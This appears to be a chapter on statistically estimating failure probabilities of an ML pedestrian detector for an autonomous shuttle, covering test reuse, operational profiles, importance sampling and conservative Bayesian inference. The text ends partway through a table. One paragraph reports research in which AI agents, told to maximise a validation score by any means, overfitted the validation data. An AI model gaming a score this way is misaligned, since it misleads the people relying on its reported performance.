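Suppose ten candidate detectors each have a pfd of exactly 10⁻³, and the engineers test them all on 2,995 encounters. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes without a miss is 40 percent. The engineers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 percent among the ten tests, which raises the requirement to 5,296 encounters. The correction works only if they fix the ten candidates before testing. If they study the misses and retrain, the next network depends on the test data, and it is safest to collect new encounters.

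Reusing test data often does less harm in practice than this example suggests. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of training settings, then picked the best by its score on separate validation data and the best by its score on the test data. Picking by test score gave a statistically significant advantage on every task, but in 20 of 24 comparisons the average advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. On the image tasks, both methods chose the same model in more than 40 percent of runs.

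Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice is relatively harmless when comparing models that were all tuned in the same way. This conclusion does not apply to a basic event, because a tenth of a percentage point, which is negligible when comparing image classifiers, is the entire value of N.

The effect also depends on how hard someone tries to raise the score. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents develop models with feedback from a validation set. Under neutral instructions, fresh agents could largely reproduce the results using the training data and a summary of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). A summary that short can carry little information about individual validation examples. The researchers then gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the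 score was more than 10 percent better than on data the agents had never seen. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) reports that the test set needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A team that tracks misses, false alarms and performance in rain on the same encounters therefore has less protection than experience with single scores suggests.

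Thresholds tuned on the test encounters need a separate check. Suppose the engineers choose the highest threshold at which the detector misses none of 3,000 encounters. The test then has no misses by construction, but for a single threshold the zero-failure bound remains valid, and the expected pfd is 1 in 3,001. If they instead tune ten thresholds this way, one for each of ten combinations of light and weather, with 300 encounters apiece, the test still has no misses, but the expected pfd is 1 in 301, or 3.3 × 10⁻³. Another 3,000 encounters, recorded after the engineers have fixed the thresholds, would contain about ten misses on average.

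### Data unlike the place of use

A confidence bound covers only random error in sampling from the population that the engineers chose. Fregonara and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. The researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to overuse of the old test sets. With 50,000 test images, the statistical uncertainty of the original ImageNet accuracy was less than half a percentage point, so accuracy on the new images fell far outside the original confidence interval.

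Driving data have a similar weakness. In the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, vehicles return to the same places in the training and test recordings. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an experiment on these datasets in which programs that draw road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse when researchers put different places in the training and test sets.

The shuttle's engineers can look for the same weakness by leaving one part of the campus or one season out of the training data and measuring the error on the omitted data separately. If that error is much higher, the pooled error rate will not hold on a new campus. If only the mix of familiar conditions differs, they can reweight the errors to match the conditions of use, but reweighting cannot correct for conditions that the test never included.

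### Adding a generalisation bound

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, proposed a way to obtain a failure probability by adding a bound on the generalisation gap to the error on the data used to build the network:

true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ).

H is the set of networks that training could have produced, D is the training data, and δ is the permitted probability that the statement is false. If the sum is too high, the engineer collects more data, retrains and recalculates. Once the sum is low enough, the engineer enters it in the hazard analysis and adds the probability that the computer itself fails. Kaindl and Kramer hoped this method would give learned components better numerical support than conventional software usually has.

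They also named two obstacles. The formula depends on the training data matching actual use, and engineers may destroy that match by adding difficult cases. The best bounds for deep networks at the time were also too high by orders of magnitude, although they ranked networks in roughly the right order.

The bounds are loose because the network depends on the training data, so the extra term has to cover every network that training could have produced. This term grows with the variety of patterns these networks can fit. Delseny and colleagues calculated that, under a classical bound of this kind, a network with a complexity of 100,000, a modest figure in deep learning, would need about 10¹⁵ training samples to reduce the extra term to 10⁻⁵. They called the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

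EASA's procedure for estimating a failure probability has since taken the same form, but the numbers have improved less. Bertran and colleagues obtained a much tighter bound by restricting what an agent could learn about the 5,000 validation examples. They told the agent only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. The bound on the difference between measured and true error was 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. A formula specific to right-or-wrong results made the bounds up to about twice as tight. These results are useful for a classifier that is wrong one time in ten, but 4.7 percentage points is 47 times the shuttle's N.

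A held-out test avoids most of this burden. The engineers freeze the detector before they draw the encounters, so the bound has to cover only one network, however complex it is. For a pfd near 10⁻³, they should therefore leave out the generalisation term and instead collect 2,995 fresh encounters with reliable labels.

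## Weighting errors by operating conditions

If rainy nights account for 2 percent of the shuttle's encounters, a random sample of 2,995 encounters contains only about 60 from rainy nights. That is too few to measure the miss rate well in a condition where the detector may do badly, so engineers often collect extra recordings of rain and darkness. These conditions are then overrepresented in the test data, and the overall miss rate no longer estimates the failure probability in service. Engineers can correct for this by measuring the miss rate in each condition separately and weighting it by how often that condition occurs in service.

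### The weighted sum

The engineers first divide the shuttle's ODD into conditions that do not overlap and that together cover every encounter within it. The overall value is then

pfd = Σ s(c) × pfd(c),

where the sum runs over the conditions c, s(c) is the share of encounters that take place in condition c, and pfd(c) is the probability of a miss in such an encounter. The shares s(c) are a coarse form of the operational profile. With invented figures for the shuttle:

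| Condition | Share of encounters | pfd in this condition | Contribution to N | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 18% |
| Dry night | 8% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 16% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 3.3 × 10⁻² | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 66% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 100% |

The total is the value of N in the tree. Even if it counted every miss correctly, a team that tested only by day would report 2 × 10⁻⁴, five times too low, and a team that tested the three conditions equally without weighting the results would report 1.2 × 10⁻², nearly twelve times too high.

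*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. It recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the separate accuracies for cats and dogs by that ratio.

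Some errors in the profile change the weighted sum much more than others. Moving three percentage points of encounters from day to dry night raises N by about 5 percent, while moving them to rainy night doubles it. Engineers should therefore spend most of their effort estimating the shares of the conditions with the highest miss rates, even if those conditions are uncommon.

### Building the profile

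No single source usually contains all the shares. For the shuttle, the engineers could combine three:

1. **Field logs.** The shuttle's records show that 10 percent of encounters happen at night.
2. **Exposure data.** Long-term weather records show that it rains during 25 percent of the night hours in which the shuttle runs.
3. **Expert judgement.** The campus security staff estimate that three quarters as many people are on the paths when it rains.

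Rain then contributes 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and dry weather 0.75, so rain accounts for 0.1875 / 0.9375 = 20 percent of night-time encounters. Multiplying by the 10 percent of encounters that happen at night gives the 2 percent in the table. Without the security staff's correction, the result would be 2.5 percent, because the calculation would treat rain's 25 percent share of night-time hours as its share of night-time encounters.

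The logs alone would give a poor estimate of the share of encounters that occur on rainy nights. Suppose a month of service contains 6,000 encounters, of which 120 took place in the rain on eight wet evenings. The number of rainy encounters depends on the weather on only 30 evenings, and eight wet evenings out of 30 are compatible with a share between roughly 0.9 and 3.4 percent. Treating the 120 encounters as independent would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 2.4 percent, which is too narrow. The wider range would put N between 7 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.4 × 10⁻³. Years of weather records would narrow it far more than another week of driving.

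The second sensor that finds overlooked pedestrians in the tests should also count the encounters for the profile. If the detector counted them itself, a kind of pedestrian that it never recognises would have a share of zero.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that profile data are in one respect easier to collect than test data, because an engineer needs to know only which inputs occur, not whether the network handled them correctly. They suggest that engineers without field data start with records from similar products, have experts adjust them, and supplement them with simulation. They also warn against taking the profile from training data, which developers usually balance.

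### How finely to divide the ODD

A realistic description of an ODD has many more than three conditions. Six properties with four values each already give 4,096 combinations. Engineers rarely have statistics for each combination, and multiplying the shares of the separate properties can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, if it rains during 10 percent of encounters and 6 percent of pedestrians carry an open umbrella, multiplication gives 0.6 percent for open umbrellas in the rain, but the correct share is 6 percent if people open umbrellas only when it rains.

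Wiesbrock proposes a way to build such a profile for driverless trains. The modeller lists the things a train can meet, such as signals, crossing roads and vehicles, and divides their properties into classes, such as short, medium and long distances. For each property, the modeller states how often each class occurs overall, and separately describes how the properties depend on each other. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination. This description is much easier to maintain than a table of every combination. Because the overall frequencies alone do not determine the probabilities of the combinations, the accuracy of the result depends on how well the modeller describes the dependencies.

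Wiesbrock suggests dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. He admits that engineers can hardly achieve this with realistic effort, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. The weighted sum is still correct when failure rates vary within a class, provided the test encounters in each class are a random sample of that class. Fine division matters most when the sample is not random. If the engineers record all their rainy nights on one well-lit avenue, the estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻² is weak evidence about the unlit path behind the library, and the two places should be separate conditions.

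### Finding failures faster

Once the engineers weight the results, they are free to test the difficult conditions more often than these occur. The estimate becomes

N ≈ Σ s(c) × k(c)/n(c),

where k(c) is the number of misses in n(c) test encounters in condition c. Its variance, which measures how much the estimate would scatter if the engineers repeated the test, is

Σ s(c)² × pfd(c) × (1 − pfd(c)) / n(c).

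The table compares four ways of dividing 3,000 test encounters. The last column gives the standard deviation.

| Day / dry night / rainy night | Expected misses | Standard deviation of the estimate of N |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 / 240 / 60 (as in service) | 3 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 35 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,920 / 540 / 540 | 19 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 200 / 200 / 2,600 | 86 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The division with 1,920 daytime encounters gives the most precise estimate. If the engineers divided the encounters in the same proportions as in service, they would need two and a half times as many to reach the same precision. The optimal division assigns encounters in proportion to s(c) × √(pfd(c) × (1 − pfd(c))), so the engineers need rough estimates of the miss rates from an earlier test.

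The test with 2,600 rainy nights finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. It measures the rainy-night miss rate very well, but its 200 daytime encounters carry 90 percent of the weight. If they contain no miss, as is likely, the estimate is too low. A single daytime miss would add 0.9/200 = 4.5 × 10⁻³ to the estimate, more than four times the true N. An analyst should not prefer this test, though developers who want examples for retraining may.

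Engineers can apply the same idea to single recordings. Suppose they have M unlabelled recordings of encounters, and labelling is expensive. They give each recording i a probability π(i) of selection, which is higher if the detector seemed unsure. They draw n recordings, label them, and estimate

N ≈ (1/n) × Σ z(i) / (M × π(i)),

where z(i) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss in a recording that was ten times as likely as average to be drawn counts as a tenth of a miss. If all recordings have the same probability, 1/M, the formula reduces to the plain share of misses. The danger lies in confident errors. If the detector misses someone without showing any sign of doubt, and that recording had a fiftieth of the average chance of selection, the miss counts fifty times. With 1,000 labelled recordings, it would add 0.05 to the estimate.

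*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight such schemes on eleven networks, with 30 repetitions each. On handwritten digits, random sampling found about 15 errors in 200 images, while an adaptive scheme called DeepEST found about 80. DeepEST starts with a random image and then favours images with suspicious scores, such as low network confidence. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), by the same researchers, introduced DeepEST and reported that its estimates were accurate, but in the larger 2024 comparison they were among the worst.

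A simpler scheme, which selects images with probability proportional to the network's uncertainty, found about 70 errors on the digits without a significant loss of precision compared with random sampling. For precision alone, the best choice was usually to group the images by score and sample at random within each group. This scheme ranked among the top three in 22 of the 24 combinations of goals and circumstances that Guerriero and colleagues examined for precise estimates. Another scheme occasionally produced wildly inaccurate estimates when the network assigned high confidence to wrong answers.

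Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on 17 language models that classify computer code. Several established schemes, including DeepEST, did not reliably beat random sampling. Two others, which spread the tests over the whole range of a risk score, did so by a modest margin. When the models had to recognise security vulnerabilities, the typical error of an estimate from 200 labels was 3.4 percentage points with random sampling and 2.8 to 3.3 points with the better of the two schemes. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, random sampling would need at most about 50 percent more labels to match that scheme.

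None of these results applies directly to a basic event with a probability of 10⁻³. The digit networks were wrong on 5 to 10 percent of images, and all but one of the code models were wrong on about a quarter or more of their inputs. At the shuttle's N, 200 random encounters would contain 0.2 misses on average. A score that picks out errors when one output in ten is wrong may not do so when one in a thousand is, because the remaining errors may be those made with high confidence. For the shuttle, dividing the test by weather and light is safer, since the engineers can observe both without relying on the detector's confidence.

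### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues take the division much further. Their conditions are tiny regions of the input space, called cells, and they calculate the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. They demonstrate the method on an artificial problem in which each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1 and the network assigns it one of two labels:

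1. **Partition the input space.** They measure how close together points with different correct labels lie, and choose cells small enough that all points in a cell should share one correct label. This gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. **Estimate each cell's probability in use.** They place a small, smooth hump over each recorded point and add up the humps. The height of the resulting surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates the probability that an input falls there.
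3. **Estimate the misclassification probability in each cell.** They draw random points from the cell, run the network on them and count the wrong labels. If a cell contains recorded points with different correct labels, they assume that the network is always wrong there.
4. **Combine the cells.** They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products. They also combine the variances to obtain an upper bound.

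The third step uses more information than an ordinary test because it examines the neighbourhood of each recorded point as well as the point itself. But most cells contain no recorded point, so nobody knows their correct label. Dong and colleagues treat the network's most frequent output in each of these cells as correct. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no error there.

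Their results suggest that this matters. The method assumes that the data follow the operational profile, so the held-out test error should estimate the same quantity. The two differ widely where data are sparse:

| Artificial dataset | Held-out test error | Estimate from the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.018 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.080 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

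Dong and colleagues attribute the gap in the main example to the network's robustness: small changes to an input rarely change its output. But a network that is consistently wrong in a region is also robust in this sense. The gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse data and much smaller for the dense data, which fits the explanation that errors in empty cells go uncounted. An estimate ten times too low is dangerous in a fault tree because it understates the risk of system failure.

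The bounds that Dong and colleagues report also need checking, because they fit the paper's formula only if the figures labeled as variances are standard deviations. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. In the main example, the estimate is 0.004891 and the reported variance is 0.000004, so the upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence should be about 0.0088, but the paper reports 0.004899.

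For real images, the number of cells becomes unmanageable. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so dividing the range of each number in half would produce 2^196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the profile from these. They then examine a limited sample of small regions around reconstructed images and calculate a weighted average. They must also assume that errors in the estimated profile and in the local misclassification rates are negligible compared with the sampling error. On the handwritten digits, the weights were so uneven that the variance fluctuated and the upper bound remained loose.

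Dong and colleagues applied the method to two robots, a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment and a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. The underwater vehicle's fault tree had the loss of a safe distance to the equipment as its top event and misclassification of an object as one of its basic events. For each robot, they compared an ordinary detector with one trained on images deliberately altered to cause errors. This training improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On the ground vehicle, it lowered the mean average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

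The method covers only the choice of label. The paper leaves object position, detection timing and tracking over several images for later work. The shuttle's N depends on timing and tracking, so the method could not provide it even if the estimates were accurate. The method is more useful for finding regions that people encounter often and where a network is fragile.

### Estimates at run time

The shuttle can also use the table's conditional values while it is driving. Michael Kläs and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed a program for this called an uncertainty wrapper, which surrounds the network without changing it. Before deployment, the engineers record measurable circumstances such as rain and light for each test case. An algorithm uses them to divide the test cases into groups with different error rates, and calculates an upper confidence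 bound on each group's rate. In service, the wrapper reads the current circumstances, finds the matching group and reports its bound. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the system is operating outside the conditions it was built for.

On a rainy night, the shuttle's wrapper would report a value of at least 3.3 × 10⁻², and the shuttle could slow down or stop service. If it never ran on rainy nights, N over the remaining encounters would fall to 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Giving up 2 percent of encounters would remove about two thirds of the risk of a miss. The analyst may enter the lower value only if the rain sensor works, so the sensor's failure becomes another basic event. The reported value is also a group average, so it does not predict whether the detector will miss the particular person ahead.

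A more ambitious approach would estimate the current error rate from new, unlabelled data. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) sets out this problem for radar. The estimator receives the trained detector, its training data and unlabelled radar echoes from the current environment, and has to calculate the detector's error rate there. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine that rate, because two environments may produce the same echoes but differ in which of them come from real targets. Any such estimate therefore depends on an assumption about how visible changes in the data relate to errors. The estimate can serve as a warning to the operator, but engineers would have to validate it against labelled data from several environments before using it in a fault tree.

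### Encounters outside the ODD

The shares in the weighted sum add up to 100 percent of the encounters inside the ODD. If the shuttle's ODD excludes snow, the tests contain no snow and N does not cover it, but snow may still begin to fall while the shuttle is on the road. An analyst who ignores this assumes that the shuttle cannot leave its ODD.

Such encounters need their own branch in the tree, with an AND gate joining two basic events: the encounter takes place outside the ODD (O), and the monitor then fails to stop the shuttle (M). Suppose O has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per encounter, or one encounter in 50 days of service, and M has a probability of 0.1 given O. Nobody has tested the detector or the laser stop in snow, so the analyst assumes that both fail and connects the branch directly to the top event. The branch contributes 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, which nearly doubles the probability of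 the top event, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Without a monitor, that probability would be about ten times its original value.

The value of M must come from tests outside the ODD. For example, months of operation in good weather without a false alarm do not show that a monitor can detect snow.

### Rare conditions

Some encounters are within the ODD but unlike anything in the test data, such as a person in a carnival costume crossing the path on a dry afternoon. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Each kind is very rare, but there are so many kinds that together they can dominate the risk, and developers may never see most of them before deployment.

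Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual encounter, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the detector misses all of them. Together they add 10⁻³ to the pfd, which doubles it. A test of 3,000 random encounters would include about three of them, almost certainly of three different kinds. If the developers retrained the detector to handle those three, the contribution from unusual encounters would fall by only 0.3 percent, to 9.97 × 10⁻⁴.

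Engineers can still estimate the overall value when some conditions are rare, because the random test includes those conditions in proportion to their frequency. Its miss rate therefore reflects their total effect, even if nobody has listed them. If engineers instead build the test from a list of conditions, weighting cannot correct for any that the list omits.

Engineers can also estimate the probability of an encounter that their list doesn't cover. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing divides the number of kinds that occurred exactly once by the total number of encounters. In the example, three unusual kinds occur once each in 3,000 encounters, so the estimated probability that the next encounter is of a kind not yet seen is 3/3,000 = 10⁻³, close to the true value. Engineers can add a condition called "other" with this probability and assume that the detector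 always misses there. The estimate is rough because it relies on only three cases, and it depends on how people sort encounters into kinds.

Dong and colleagues consider the task easier for self-driving cars because developers have collected millions of miles of road data. More data helps, but as with the move to a new campus, kinds of encounter missing from the data matter more when the claimed pfd is smaller. Koopman's argument is therefore much stronger against claims of very low failure probabilities than against the shuttle's N.

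### Choosing between an average and a conditional value

An average is suitable if the analyst compares the top event with a target for the whole service and no other event in the same cut set depends on the condition. The shuttle meets the second requirement only because the example has so far stipulated that N and B are independent. Suppose instead that the laser stop fails in one of ten encounters on rainy nights and in 0.8 percent of the others. Its average is still 10⁻². But the detector and the laser stop now tend to fail on the same nights, and the cut set has to be calculated separately for each condition:

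Σ s(c) × N(c) × B(c) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the averages of N and B gives 10⁻⁵, which is about seven times too low because it ignores that both values depend on the operating condition. The analyst should evaluate the whole tree once for each condition, using that condition's values, and then take the weighted average of the top-event probabilities.

Decisions about a particular condition also require conditional values. Even with an independent laser stop, the probability of the top event on a rainy night is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, 30 times the average. The average is of little use to a campus deciding whether to run the shuttle in the rain, or to a cleaner who walks home across the campus every night. An investigator of an accident in the rain also needs the rainy-night value.

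## Making conservative Bayesian claims from few or no failures

Weighting errors by operating condition does not help if the engineers have too few encounters. Suppose the shuttle's detector has handled 1,000 encounters without a miss. The zero-failure rule then supports a pfd below 3 × 10⁻³ at 95 percent confidence, a bound three times the value of N in the tree. But engineers usually have other evidence about a detector, such as how the same developer's earlier detectors performed. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. The result depends on how the assessor turns the evidence into numbers, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) reduces the number of judgements this requires.

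### What testing alone can show

The aviation limit for catastrophic conditions, about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is far beyond the reach of testing. At 95 percent confidence, a component with exactly that failure rate must have only a 5 percent chance of running for the whole test without a failure:

e^(−t × 10⁻⁹) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running side by side. Butler and Finelli drew attention to this problem in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (1993), as did Littlewood and Strigini in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems* (1993).

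Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95 percent confidence that a car does at least as well, its makers would need to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

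Testing can support more modest claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, note that the software-based protection system at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had a target pfd of 10⁻³. About 4,600 failure-free demands are enough to support that figure at 99 percent confidence. The shuttle's N is about the same size. If the campus wanted to remove the laser stop, however, N would have to fall to 10⁻⁵ to keep the top event as rare as before, and showing this would take one shuttle four years of testing.

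### Updating a Beta prior

In Bayesian inference, the assessor describes the unknown pfd with a probability distribution. The prior distribution expresses what the assessor believes before the test, and the posterior distribution what the assessor should believe after it. A common choice of prior is the Beta distribution, whose density at a pfd of x is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1).

A Beta(α, β) prior on the failure probability has mean α/(α + β). After k failures in n independent demands, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters α + k and β + n − k. The prior thus acts roughly like an earlier test with α failures and β successes.

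With α = β = 1, the prior is uniform over pfds between 0 and 1. After n demands without a failure, the posterior mean pfd is 1/(n + 2), and the probability of another m demands without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If m equals n, this is about one half. Under this prior, a system that has run for a year without failure therefore has only about an even chance of doing so for another year.

Different priors can lead to very different conclusions from the same record. Salako and Zhao compare three Beta priors that all have a mean of 10⁻⁴. The last two columns of the table show how each one changes after 10,000 demands without a failure.

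| Prior | Confidence before testing that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴ | Confidence afterwards | Mean pfd afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% | 80% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 86% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 98% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three assessors began with the same average and saw the same test, but their final averages differ by a factor of seven because their priors have different shapes. Beta(0.1, 1,000) gives much more probability to values very close to zero, and a run of successes favours those values. Few assessors could explain why their knowledge of a detector fits one of these curves better than another.

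### How CBI works

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011 so that assessors would not have to specify a whole curve. The procedure has four steps:

1. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence justifies, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴".
2. The assessor chooses the quantity to report, such as the probability that the detector misses the next pedestrian.
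3. A calculation considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, however odd its shape, and updates each one with the test results.
4. The assessor reports the least favourable answer.

There are infinitely many such priors, but the search is manageable. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that it is enough to consider priors that concentrate the probability of each stated interval on a single point. In the example, 90 percent of the probability sits at some point x₁ between 0 and 10⁻⁴, and 10 percent at some point x₂ between 10⁻⁴ and 1. After n demands without a failure, the probability q of a failure on the next demand is

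q = [0.9 × x₁(1 − x₁)ⁿ + 0.1 × x₂(1 − x₂)ⁿ] / [0.9 × (1 − x₁)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − x₂)ⁿ].

The denominator is the probability of passing the test, and the numerator is the probability of passing it and then failing on the next demand. The assessor needs the values of x₁ and x₂ that make q as large as possible. Corollary 1 of Salako and Muhammad's paper supplies them. In this example x₁ is 10⁻⁴, the highest value allowed, and x₂ satisfies

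1 − q = (1 − x₂) × (n + 1)/n.

The worst x₂ is large enough to raise q but small enough that the detector could still pass the test. A detector with a pfd of 0.5 would almost never pass 1,000 demands, and one with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ would hardly raise q. For n = 1,000, the worst value is x₂ = 1.14 × 10⁻³. A detector with this pfd passes the test 32 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Passing the test therefore reduces the assessor's doubt from 10 percent to 3.8 percent, and q comes to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

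The table shows q for tests of different lengths. In the third column, the assessor is also 50 percent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁵. The last column shows the result with the uniform prior.

| Demands without a failure | CBI, one belief | CBI, two beliefs | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
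| 10,000 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 1.004 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

With one belief, q never falls below 10⁻⁴, however long the test lasts. The assessor only claimed that the pfd is probably at most 10⁻⁴, so it could be exactly 10⁻⁴, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent probability there. Testing can remove the remaining doubt that the pfd is higher, but it cannot lower this limit. Adding the second belief lowers the limit to 10⁻⁵. As the assessor adds more beliefs, the CBI result approaches the result from an ordinary, fully specified prior.

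The uniform prior gives a result 20 times higher than CBI after 100 demands and ten times lower after 100,000. It is more pessimistic at first because it gives a probability of only 1 in 10,000 that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, whereas the CBI assessor starts at 90 percent. The CBI result is therefore conservative only for someone who can justify that 90 percent. The two-point priors are the least favourable ones consistent with the few things the assessor was willing to state, and Salako and Muhammad caution that they do not describe what the assessor actually thinks.

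### Confidence in a bound

Assessors often want to report how confident they are that the pfd is below some required limit b. For this claim they need a belief about a stricter value ε, usually the goal the developers were aiming for. If the prior confidence in that goal is θ, then n demands without a failure justify a confidence of at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The least favourable prior here puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. Suppose the shuttle's developers aimed for an N of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the campus wants 95 percent confidence in 10⁻³.

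| Prior confidence that the developers met their goal | Encounters needed without a miss | Days of service |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,679 | 18 |
| 70% | 2,620 | 13 |
| 90% | 934 | 5 |

The zero-failure rule uses no prior belief and requires 2,995 encounters, so the assessor saves time only by starting with substantial confidence. The goal also has to be stricter than the limit. If both were 10⁻³, the formula would give θ for every n, so testing would never change the assessor's confidence.

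*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this approach to self-driving cars because earlier calculations of the necessary mileage had ignored everything engineers know before a road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) later compared the approach with RAND's calculation and found that 69 million miles without a fatality were needed, instead of RAND's 275 million. The formula above gives the figure of 69 million if the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the fatality rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. That rate is about a hundred times lower than that of human drivers, so this is a very strong belief to hold about a car before it has driven on public roads.

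The advantage disappears if fatalities occur. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers, and a car with that rate would have about 43 fatal events over this distance. With the prior beliefs that Zhao and colleagues chose, CBI requires 10 to 20 times as many miles after 43 fatalities as the other methods do. Those beliefs allowed rates as low as 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, and once failures have occurred, the least favourable choice is to put the assessor's confidence at that extreme. A car that good would almost never have 43 fatal events, so the assessor needs many more miles before such a low rate becomes more plausible than a higher one.

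### When encounters are not independent

All these formulas assume that demands are independent. Encounters on the same sunny afternoon are not, and an assessor may also doubt whether the test could have revealed a failure at all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include such doubts in the calculation. They add a second unknown to the pfd x, namely the probability λ that a failure follows directly after another failure. If λ equals x, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, both failures and successes come in clusters. The probability of n demands without a failure becomes

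(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

In the extreme case of λ = 1, the probability of passing is 1 − x for every n. A detector with a pfd of 0.1 would then have a 90 percent chance of passing a test of any length, because one success would guarantee all the others.

Even a slight suspicion of clustering can dominate the result. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system completes 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming independence, CBI puts the upper limit on the pfd at 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99 percent confidence. If the assessor assigns just 0.35 percent probability to positive correlation, they report a limit of 0.1, over 2,000 times higher. (Their formula gives an even higher limit, about 0.26, with the prior confidence of 70 percent that reproduces the figure of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵.)

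For example, in the same calculation for the shuttle, the assessor is again 90 percent confident that N is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ and wants to claim 10⁻³, but now assigns 1 percent probability to positive correlation.

| Encounters without a miss | Confidence, assuming independence | Confidence with 1 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
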